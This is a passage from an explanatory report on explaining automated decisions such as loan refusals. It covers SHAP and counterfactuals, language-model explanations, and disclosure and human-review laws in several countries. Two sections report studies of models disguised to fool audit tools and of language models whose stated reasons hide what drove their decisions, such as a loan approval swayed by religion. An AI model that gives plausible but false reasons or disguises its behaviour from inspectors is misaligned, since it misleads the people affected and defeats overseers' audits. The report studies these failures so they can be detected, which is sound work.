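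Readable models are harder to make for images and text because a single pixel or word means little. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples, such as a bird's head with the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow. These comparisons determine the answer, so they accurately explain it. The networks were roughly as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, though harder to train. A person can see which heads the network rated as similar, but can't always tell why it rated them that way.

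Her main examples don't include text, and a readable model could hardly summarise a file of letters and payslips. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful. An institution can sometimes avoid the problem by having a language model copy facts from the documents into a table and a readable model decide from the table. A clerk can check the copied facts against the documents. This works for a payslip, but much less well for a research proposal, whose quality doesn't fit into columns.

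Rudin proposes two rules. Under the stricter one, an institution could not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. Under the weaker one, it would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. The weaker rule is probably the better starting point, because it would produce the numbers needed to enforce the stricter one. Both give a company that sells black boxes a reason to make only a half-hearted attempt at a readable model, so others should be able to try with the same data. The Dutch draft guidance instead focuses on whether an organisation can explain its system, regardless of how accurate the alternatives are. A student thesis by Loredan, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, links the duty to explain to the GDPR's requirement to build data protection into systems from the start.

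### Shapley values

Institutions that keep their complex models often explain them with feature attribution. The most popular methods use Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to explain predictions and called the result SHAP. When a model scores an applicant, the facts about her are the players, and the payoff is the difference between her score and the average score.

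To find the share of one fact, i, a computer starts out knowing nothing about the applicant and learns her facts one at a time. It notes how much the score moves when it learns i, then averages this over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of facts and S is a set of facts given to the computer before i. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. f(S) is the expected score when the computer has only the facts in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those facts come before i. With three facts, i comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third.

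The order in which facts are added matters because most models are not simple sums. In the refused loan applicant's case, average values stand in for any facts not yet added. Adding her low income first lowers her predicted probability of repaying by about 8 percentage points, while adding it last lowers it by about 12. The Shapley value is the average change over all the orders, here a drop of about 10 points.

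The calculation is easier for z, the score that the bank converts into a probability, because z is a sum. Lundberg and Lee show that if the inputs are independent, each fact's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose applicants on average earn 50,000, have missed 0.5 payments and have lived at the same address for six years.

| Fact | Her value | Average | Calculation | Share of z |
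|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands | 40 | 50 | 0.05 × (40 − 50) | −0.50 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 × (1 − 0.5) | −0.45 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | 0.1 × (2 − 6) | −0.40 |

The average applicant has a z of 1.65. The three shares add up to −1.35, which is the whole difference between that average and this applicant's z of 0.30. Her letter would list income as the main reason.

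But the bank would still have refused her if she had earned the average income. Her z would have been 0.80 and her probability of repaying 0.69, just below the bank's threshold of 0.70. Without the missed payment, she would have got the loan, as the earlier table shows. The method ranks the missed payment second because it compares her with an average applicant, who has missed half a payment, so it counts only half of hers.

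Both accounts are correct. The Shapley values describe how she differs from the average applicant, and the counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision. The choice of comparison group also matters. Her income had no share in the earlier comparison with people who only just passed, so the bank could truthfully list income first in the letter or leave it out. A law that requires the "main reasons" leaves this choice to the bank unless it also specifies the comparison.

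*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares SHAP with counterfactuals in three case studies and concludes that a factor with a large importance weight may have no effect on the decision. A counterfactual is usually more useful in a letter to a refused applicant, while SHAP suits a developer who wants to know why a whole group scored below average.

### Misleading attributions and disagreement between methods

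The true reasons for a real system's decisions are usually unknown, so researchers have often tested attribution methods on models they built themselves. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested both SHAP and LIME, another popular method, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. The researchers built models that decided entirely by race or sex, then disguised them by making them behave differently on the artificial cases that explanation software generates.

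The researchers used data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the German data, the disguised model still decided by sex, but LIME ranked the size of the loan instalment relative to income as the most important factor in 91% of the test cases. On the other two datasets, LIME ranked a meaningless decoy first in every case. SHAP ranked the decoy first in 84% to 100% of cases across the three datasets, though it did better with two decoys. The disguise was imperfect against SHAP, because the disguised models matched the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases.

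The experiment shows that a dishonest institution could pass an inspection that relied on these tools, but it doesn't show how often an honest institution's explanations are wrong.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies about their ordinary use of explanation methods. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

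The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, which covered criminal records, loans, news articles and images. One measure was the share of top factors that two methods ranked in the same position, which was below 10% for most pairs of methods on news articles. Methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, who were each described by 20 facts, than about defendants, who were described by seven. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about simple models. But on images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed when both were applied to the same large patches.

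In a final study, data scientists compared pairs of explanations and chose which to trust. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. This is the more worrying result. Two methods can disagree and both be right, as in the loan example, but a bank can benefit from this only if its staff know which question each method answers.

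*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Staff would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

Theoretical work has found problems even when the software calculates Shapley values exactly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game theory behind them doesn't match what people want from an explanation, except in narrow settings. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can assign importance to a fact that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that is relevant.

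A relevant fact can receive zero credit, as this invented example shows. Suppose half of all applicants have a guarantor and, independently, half are tenants and half are homeowners. A guarantor raises a tenant's score by 1 point and lowers a homeowner's by 3. For a tenant with a guarantor, adding the guarantor to the calculation before her housing status lowers the expected score by 0.5, because the calculation still averages over tenants and homeowners. Adding it after her housing status raises the expected score by 0.5. The average of these two changes is zero, so her letter would not mention the guarantor, although she would lose a point without one.

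People also can't always use attributions to decide what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, a fact about an applicant can have the same attribution under two models even though raising its value would help her under one and hurt her under the other. Someone who sees only the attribution may do no better than guessing. The invented loan model avoids this problem because more income always helps, which is a good reason to require the same kind of consistency from any model that scores borrowers.

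Correlated facts cause another difficulty. Suppose a bank records both an applicant's salary and her taxable income, which are nearly the same. It could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on salary and the other mostly on taxable income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of factors can then be faithful, stable and complete. If the ranking follows each model, it changes whenever retraining shifts the weight from one fact to the other, and if it stays the same, it is wrong about one of the models. The bank can avoid this by not ranking the two facts against each other, but then the ranking is incomplete. For an applicant, "your income, by either measure" would still be a good reason. The paper also offers a template for disclosing when a ranking is unstable, and a regulator could ask for this disclosure without resolving the theoretical dispute.

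### Whether language models name their real reasons

Attribution methods suit language models poorly, because these models process whole documents rather than a short list of facts. Institutions can instead ask the model for its reasons, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately describe how the model reached its answer, from plausible ones, which convince people whether or not they are true. Explanations from a model trained on human writing will usually sound plausible.

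Early tests looked for explanations that were plausible but not faithful. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues did this with prompts designed to expose such explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checked models' explanations against the models' later answers. For example, if a model says certain words decided its answer, removing them should change the answer. The results depended so much on the model and the task that the paper advises against trusting such explanations in general. In 2025 Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

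Newer tests come closer to institutional decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models decide on invented loan and university applications and on job applicants' résumés. They changed one detail at a time, checked whether this affected the decisions, and read the models' reasoning to see whether it gave the detail as a reason.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application included a sentence saying they belonged to a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model gave religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in the first and said her creditworthiness outweighed them in the second. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations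 would have found its argument about debt sensible.

The researchers found similar hidden effects in hiring, mostly of three to five points, and often in favour of women or of applicants with names associated with black Americans. They don't claim that every such effect is unfair. In the models' favour, 83% of the combinations of model and detail that showed no hidden effect were ruled out because the model did mention the detail. About a third of the reported effects are too uncertain to rule out zero. Still, if a bank received 100,000 applications, an effect of 3.7 points would change the outcome of thousands, and no applicant could discover it from her letter.

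Other experiments suggest that much of a model's written reasoning doesn't drive its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two chains of reasoning were almost as similar as when the answers matched. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer, though for some models there were very few cases of opposite answers. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), only 14.1% of the steps DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote were necessary to its answer. Asking it to justify every step made it write more steps but raised that share only to 15.4%.

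In the DeepSeek test, the model judged 100 short texts as positive or negative, which it could probably do without writing out its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues cite researchers who argue that models need written reasoning when a task is complex enough. Even then, the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

*RFEval* (2026) distinguishes the reasoning a model writes first, the explanation it then gives, and its final answer. Where mismatches occur between them depends on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, 77% of mismatches were between the explanation and the answer, while for R1-Llama-70B, 84% were between the reasoning and the explanation. An institution that stores only the explanation may miss these mismatches, so a decision record should contain the reasoning, the explanation and the answer.

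*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of four models, reports that stated reasoning tends to be more faithful in languages for which models have less training data. A ministry that works in Dutch should therefore not assume that results from English apply.

Training can raise a model's faithfulness score, but a higher score doesn't mean a better decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) looked closely at 15 explanations that had improved sharply on several measures. In many, the reasoning now matched the answer better, but four of the 15 answers were wrong. A bank could likewise get a faithful explanation of a bad reason for refusing an applicant. The applicant would be better off with that explanation than with one that made the decision look better than it was, because she could contest the real reason.

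### Explanations that are sometimes wrong but still useful

Rudin's argument that a partly unreliable explanation deserves no trust is too strong. People rely on weather forecasts and medical tests that are sometimes wrong, because somebody has measured how often. Supporters of explanation methods say it is also possible to measure how often explanations of a complex model are wrong, and two studies from 2026 try to do so.

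Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no decisions about patients, employees, bank customers and others, and to explain each one. Another model saw the decision and predicted what the first would decide in a similar case, once with the explanation and once without it. The similar cases came from real data and differed in at most two facts. The researchers calculated

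gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement (0.09/0.30). Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own account contains some information about its workings that an outsider lacks.

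In the same test, between about 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Larger models were usually less misleading than the smallest ones, but even the best misled in about 6% of cases. Models released since then may do better or worse.

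*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* takes a similar approach to testing attribution methods. It turns the explanations into a predictor and compares that predictor with the black box. The gap is small on the datasets it examines, so an institution could keep the more accurate model and lose little of what a readable one would have shown. The study also shows why checks matter, because a programming mistake during development inverted all the LIME explanations. The researchers caught it and added a test for it, which runs LIME on a model whose output is known to increase with a certain input.

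These results justify the use of explanations by auditors, who look at many cases and can tolerate some errors. They give weaker support for putting an explanation in a refusal letter, because the European judges require an account of the procedure "actually applied" to the person, and an average gain of a third is little evidence that the explanation in a particular letter is true.

A better test would use the institution's own system and past cases. An independent tester would change the facts an explanation names and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. The tester would also change facts the explanation leaves out, such as religion, and check whether the decision stays the same. If the loan letter says the missed payment decided the case, removing the missed payment should produce an approval, and in the invented model it does. If the letter implies that an average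 income would have been enough, the test would show that this is wrong. Language models need repeated runs because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, their explanations can vary as well as their answers.

The tester should then train the best readable model available on the same data and compare its accuracy with that of the institution's system. If the two are equally accurate, the institution has little reason to keep the opaque one. If the readable model is clearly worse, the choice depends on how many explanations failed and whom the extra errors would harm. The studies described here mostly use public datasets and invented applicants, so they can't settle the choice for any particular bank, but a regulator with access to the bank's system could.

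## The case for governing by jurisdiction and by type of decision

A regulator can test a bank's model only if a law lets it demand access. Supporters of the jurisdictional approach think every kind of disclosure likewise depends on a legal power to demand it. They consider an institution accountable when an authority can make it answer and punish it for refusing.

The approach has two forms, and many laws combine them. In the first, each country, state or province sets and enforces its own disclosure rules. In the second, lawmakers reserve certain decisions for people. For example, an employer may use software to monitor staff, but a person must decide whether to fire them.

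### Courts, penalties and consent

Courts can force an institution to release information it has refused to give. Civio got the code of the Spanish electricity program this way, after the ministry and two lower courts had refused its request. Penalties give institutions a reason to comply before anyone sues. Quebec, for example, can fine a company up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover for failing to tell people about automated decisions.

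Legislators also have the authority to settle questions that testing can't. An engineer can measure how many creditworthy applicants a model rejects, but not how many such rejections the public should accept in exchange for faster loans. Legislators can decide that, and voters who disagree can vote them out of office.

Legislators often move towards what companies want. In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems every year and report problems to the attorney general within 90 days. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Jones Walker, notes that the state replaced this law in May 2026, before it had taken effect, and dropped all three duties. California's privacy agency narrowed its rules after critics complained that they could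 cover spreadsheets and calculators, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Banks have more time to lobby than the people they refuse, but those people can comment on a draft law and have no say in a bank's own policy.

Penalties also need someone to impose them. Colorado set aside $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming the state's law department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

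### How the laws differ

The table compares seven of these laws. Where a law has several parts, it shows the part on individual decisions.

| Law | Trigger | Who is told what | When | Main exemptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Customers, staff and job applicants: purpose, logic, right to opt out; on request, how the system was used on them | Before use; within 45 days of a request, or 90 with an extension | Most small businesses; no opt-out where a human appeal exists | Privacy agency and attorney general |
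| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Person affected: that a system is in use; after a bad outcome, its role and how to get more information, corrections and a review | Before use; within 30 days of a bad outcome | Most health care bodies, many insurers, fraud prevention | Attorney general only |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | Decision based exclusively on automated processing | Person affected: that it was automated; on request, the data, reasons and principal factors | By the time of the decision; then on request | Decisions in which a person takes part | Privacy commission; fines |
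| Australia's privacy principles 1.7 to 1.9, from 10 December 2026 | A program makes, or contributes substantially and directly to, a decision that could significantly affect someone | Anyone who reads the privacy policy: kinds of data and kinds of decision | At all times | Most businesses with turnover of A$3 million or less | Information commissioner; civil penalties |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Person affected: information about the decision and ways to contest it | After the decision | Separate rules for police and intelligence agencies | Data protection regulator; up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
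| South Korea's privacy law | Fully automated decision with a significant effect on rights or duties | Public: criteria and procedures; person affected: an explanation | In advance; on request | Automated decisions that administrative law authorises | Privacy commission; fines |
| China's privacy law | Automated decision with a major effect on someone's rights or interests | Person affected: an explanation | On request | Matters the law keeps confidential | Regulators, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover; courts |

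Two more laws partly overlap with these. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, whose requirements start in 2027, regulates tools for employment decisions. According to a comparison of laws on the legal site Mondaq, it can apply even after a person has genuinely reviewed the case, if the system's output was a substantial factor in the decision. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires notice of high-impact AI and, where technically feasible, an explanation of its results, but the government has promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

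The case of the clerk who spent 40 seconds on the refused loan and let the score stand shows how much the trigger matters. In Quebec, a lender could argue that the decision was not exclusively automated because a person took part. In Britain, the dispute would be over whether 40 seconds of attention is meaningful.

Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a note from another law firm, sets out California's more specific test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The clerk had the authority but hardly had time to read the payslips, so under California's test the system had probably replaced human judgement. Nobody would need to resolve this in Colorado, because the score affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor.

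The California Privacy Protection Agency defends its narrower rule, which covers only decisions made without human involvement, by arguing that these decisions carry a higher risk. The rule also gives companies a reason to let reviewers have the time and power to disagree with the system. But each company first judges for itself whether its reviewers are involved enough to exempt it, and an applicant who receives no notice is unlikely to question that judgement.

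California's rules would do little for a bank's loan applicants, since the state's privacy law exempts most data that federal financial privacy law covers. They matter more to job applicants and tenants. According to an article on Mondaq, the information a business must give them on request includes what role the system's output played in the decision and whether a human was involved. Employers don't have to offer an opt-out for some hiring tools, but they must still give applicants notice and answer their requests for this information.

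Colorado's law applies in more cases but requires less in the letter. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the bank must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, version and provider, and which categories of data it used. The applicant can have a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected, but not the score of 0.57, because the law excludes predictions and scores from correction. The statute does not explicitly require the bank to give reasons for the decision, but draft rules from August did, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). A lender can use its federal credit notice as the Colorado letter if the notice also contains what Colorado requires.

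In Quebec, a loan applicant would be entitled to the reasons and principal factors behind the decision, but only if no clerk had taken part in it. She would be best off with Colorado's rule for when an explanation is owed and Quebec's rule for what it must contain. The Australian rules would not entitle her to an explanation, since a lender can comply with a few paragraphs in its privacy policy.

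Colorado's law also lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it would not help families like those in the Dutch scandal, at least when a government office makes the decision. The state's law department has written that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

### The federal challenge to Colorado's law

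In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Department of Justice to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The president can't cancel a state law by order, so his administration needs Congress or a judge to override it.

Its first case came in April 2026, when Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law. The company argued that the law's discrimination provisions would force developers to alter their models' outputs to suit the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The Department of Justice joined the case two weeks later.

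Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the Colorado AI Act, and on 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) issued an order that also covers any replacement law. The order gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts its final implementing rules to request an injunction. The attorney general may not begin enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and may not later enforce the law against violations that occurred before then. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treat this as a halt for everyone, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the underlying agreement as protecting only xAI.

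Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). xAI has until 17 December if the deadline is counted from that day. But the rules become final only 20 days after publication, so the company could argue for a later date.

The statute still takes effect on 1 January 2027. A bank might illegally withhold a notice that month, with the court ruling in March. If the order protects everyone, Colorado can never penalise the bank under this law, even if the state wins the case. The applicant can't sue under it either, because the legislature let only the attorney general enforce it. This spares companies many lawsuits, but it also allowed a single agreement with the attorney general to suspend all enforcement.

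The new law should be easier to defend than the old one. xAI attacked the old law's duty to prevent discrimination, which the new law leaves out, and American courts usually let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own services. xAI could still object that explaining a decision goes beyond disclosing plain facts.

The Federal Trade Commission has argued in a proposed policy statement that some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI outputs may conflict with federal consumer law. The statement was still a proposal in mid-October. The argument has little bearing on disclosure, because telling an applicant her score does not change it.

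Companies reasonably complain about the number of different rules. A firm that sells one hiring tool across the country must work out whether it "substantially replaces" a person in California and whether it "materially influences" a decision in Colorado. A single federal law could fix this, but so far the administration has attacked state laws without offering a general disclosure rule to replace them. If Colorado's law no longer applied, loan applicants would still have their federal right to reasons, but people turned down for jobs have no comparable general right.

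### The European delay

The European Union has a single AI law for all its members and has postponed much of it. The high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring and hiring were due in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards were not ready.

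The delay matters beyond the 16 months because the AI Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sells a scoring model in November 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would apply if it sold the model a month later. How long it avoids them will depend on whether regulators count retraining as a significant change. Until the duties apply, people refused by an automated decision in Europe have to rely on the GDPR.

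### Decisions reserved for people

California has gone furthest among American states in reserving a decision for humans. Its No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to firing and disciplining employees from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the output, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, reproduces the text in *SB 947* (2026).

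Suppose a warehouse scores workers by how long their scanners are idle, and the software recommends firing a man whose scanner was broken. His manager sees the long gaps in the scanner log and confirms the recommendation. The California statute lets a manager support an AI-driven firing with either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews, although PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that other evidence is required. Checking the same faulty log is therefore arguably enough under the statute, even though it can't reveal the fault, which the manager would have found by talking to the worker.

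National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law also doesn't define "primarily", so the warehouse could say that the score was only one of several factors. Legislators partly dealt with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This puts the burden on the side that holds the records, which the European rules on automated decisions don't clearly do. But the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination, so an employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it fires someone.

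The dismissed man receives a separate notice, which must state that the employer relied primarily on a system, that a human corroborated the result, and whom he can contact. The notice need not give the reasons for his dismissal. He can request a description of his data, which might reveal the idle scanner. The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. One penalty would matter little to a large employer, but a court can also award punitive damages.

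Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported. That bill would have covered hiring and promotion as well as dismissal, protected independent contractors, and required notice before an employer used a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It would therefore have protected a gig driver whose app blocks his account, whereas the 2026 law covers only employees.

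Europe protects that driver better. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a person must decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account, even if the worker is self-employed. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can demand a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The worker can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The directive combines a trigger almost as broad as Colorado's with the reasons that Quebec requires, but it covers only platform work.

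Since Royal Decree-Law 9/2021, Spain has required companies to inform workers collectively about algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal. A company must tell its works council, which its employees elect, about the parameters, rules and instructions behind these algorithms. The decree followed a dispute over delivery riders, but this duty applies to companies in every industry. A works council can see that the software penalises everyone on the night shift, which no worker could tell from an individual notice. The duty does not help people in companies without elected representatives, or rejected job applicants, who have no representatives on the council.

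California also reserved other work for people in 2026. PYMNTS reports that hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) mentions a law that stops lawyers from handing their core work entirely to AI. Licensing makes these rules easier to enforce, because a doctor or lawyer who merely signs what the software produced risks losing a licence, while a warehouse manager faces no comparable risk.

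### What should count as human involvement

Colorado has the most demanding definition of a human review, which an applicant can request after a bad outcome. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the system's output, and must not default to it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and know the principal factors behind the output and the system's main limitations. In the warehouse, the manager would probably have to look beyond the score, though a scanner log might still count as primary evidence.

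A company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review's summary of the adopted rules, a company that refuses a review must support the refusal with specific evidence. The rules list factors such as the possible harm, the cost and whether qualified staff are available. A lender could therefore refuse to review a disputed decision about a store card more easily than one about a mortgage.

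An inspector can check authority, training and access to evidence on paper. Independence is harder to check, since constant agreement with a system is weak evidence of whether a person is deferring to it. Colorado's August draft proposed that if a decision-maker saw a score and the outcome matched it, regulators would presume that the score influenced the decision unless the company had evidence to the contrary. An honest company might find it difficult to prove that a manager would have reached the same conclusion alone. It could do so by having her record her own assessment before she sees the score, though this would take some time.

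Reserving a decision for a person can be justified even if people are not more accurate than software, because a manager can ask the worker about his scanner, notice a fact that nobody thought to collect, and later explain herself to a court. Taft questions whether people will keep making better decisions than machines, and if the software makes fewer mistakes, some workers could lose their jobs because the decision was reserved. That is a strong objection to reserving every decision about credit or scheduling, but a weaker one for dismissals, which are rarer and do much more harm when they are wrong. Even for dismissals, reserving the decision achieves little if the manager has no time to disagree with the software.

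### A model, a bank and an applicant in three places

Suppose the refused applicant lives in Colorado and applied online to a bank in Germany, which uses a scoring model from a company in South Korea. She wants to know why the bank refused her.

Her strongest claim is probably in Germany. The GDPR binds an organisation based in the EU even when the person affected lives elsewhere. If the decision counts as automated, the bank owes her an explanation of the procedure it actually applied, and she can complain to a German regulator or sue in a German court. From December 2027 the AI Act will bind the bank, and also the Korean company because it sells its model in the EU. But the Act lists affected persons "located in the Union" among those it covers, so the bank could argue that she has no right to an explanation under the Act.

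In Colorado, the bank is a deployer if it does business in the state, and lending to residents probably counts. The Korean company is bound only if it also does business there, which it probably doesn't if it sells only to the bank in Germany. In that case, Colorado law doesn't require it to document its model for the bank. The bank must tell her about the system and its data only to the extent that the developer provides the information under that duty, so the bank could claim that it received none. American credit law would require the bank to give her the principal reasons for its decision if the lending counts as taking place in the United States.

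Korean law offers the woman in Colorado little if the Korean company only licensed its model to the bank, since the company neither made the decision nor handled her data. If the company ran the model itself and sent the bank finished scores, its role would be larger, and those scores could count as decisions under the SCHUFA ruling. But the GDPR covers companies outside Europe mainly when they deal with people in Europe, so it probably would not apply to a Korean company scoring someone in Colorado.

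She therefore has to pursue her best claim in a foreign country, possibly in German, over a loan she may no longer need. Colorado's attorney general could act for her once the court order ends, but would struggle to collect a penalty from a bank with no property in the United States. If the bank moved to a country with no such rules, she would lose that claim too, even though the Korean company's model would work as before.

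### Standards, the convention and trade treaties

Technical standards can close part of the gap between the provider and the bank. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, lets an outside auditor certify that a company has procedures for assessing and documenting its systems. A German bank can insist on the certificate wherever its supplier is based. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so it doesn't show that a particular refusal was correct.

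Legislators decide how much legal protection a company gets for following a standard. Colorado's 2024 law would have given companies a defence if they followed a recognised framework and found and fixed their violations. Jones Walker notes that the 2026 law removed this defence. In the EU, a provider that follows the official standards under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, so the late arrival of those standards helped to postpone the Act.

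The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states that ratify it to ensure that institutions document AI systems with significant effects on human rights. These states must also ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that such a system made or substantially informed. If Germany, South Korea and the United States all ratified it, their rules might become more alike and their regulators might cooperate more. Ratification would not give the applicant a claim against the bank, because each state chooses how to apply the convention to private companies.

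Some trade treaties limit when governments can demand source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each country to require access to another's source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling or using the software there. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain contains a similar ban. Canada could therefore have difficulty requiring every American supplier to publish its code. But the North American treaty lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation or case, with safeguards against disclosure. This would usually be enough for an auditor who wants to find out why a model refused someone. It is less useful to journalists and researchers who want to look for faults before an investigation has opened. These limits would not have stopped the Spanish order to disclose BOSCO's code, because the Spanish state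 owned the program.

### Where shared records can take the place of local rules

The various laws require much of the same information. The bank could write the American statement of reasons, the Colorado description of the system's role and the European explanation from a single decision record. If the Korean company publishes a commitment to its model, a regulator in Germany and the applicant's lawyer in Denver can each check it against the same file without having to trust each other. A common format for describing and verifying decisions could replace much of the local paperwork.

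The bank and its provider can also fill gaps in the law by contract. The Korean company may owe the bank no documentation under Colorado law, but the bank can refuse to buy the model without it. They can also agree in advance which court will settle a dispute. Large banks can bargain for these terms, while a small lender may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

How long the bank keeps the record still depends on local law. Colorado's minimum of three years is longer than those in American credit law and in the AI Act's rules on logs, but a German regulator might not accept a Colorado statute as sufficient reason to keep personal data that long. Local law also determines whether a trade secret outweighs the applicant's interest, and whether a lender may use her age or address. These differences come from disagreements about what people are owed, so engineers can't remove them with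 a better file format.

Even if the bank has kept the record well, the applicant has no contract that entitles her to it. If the bank refuses to hand it over, she needs a regulator or court with authority over the bank.

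## The case for testing results instead of explaining decisions

If a court makes the bank hand over its decision record, the applicant learns how the bank handled her loan, but not whether its system makes more mistakes about people like her. Advocates of outcome testing would look for those mistakes in the system's results, much as regulators judge a medicine by what happens to the patients who take it. They can also cite writers who doubt that disclosure gives outsiders much control, or that institutions should have to explain a machine's decisions more fully than an employee's.

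### Seeing a system without controlling it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency. One is that exposure changes little when the institution is powerful enough to ignore it. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have survived repeated calls for openness. An institution can also meet a disclosure duty by releasing so much material that nobody finds the important page. And people with full access to a system may still not understand it. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say exactly what caused the error.

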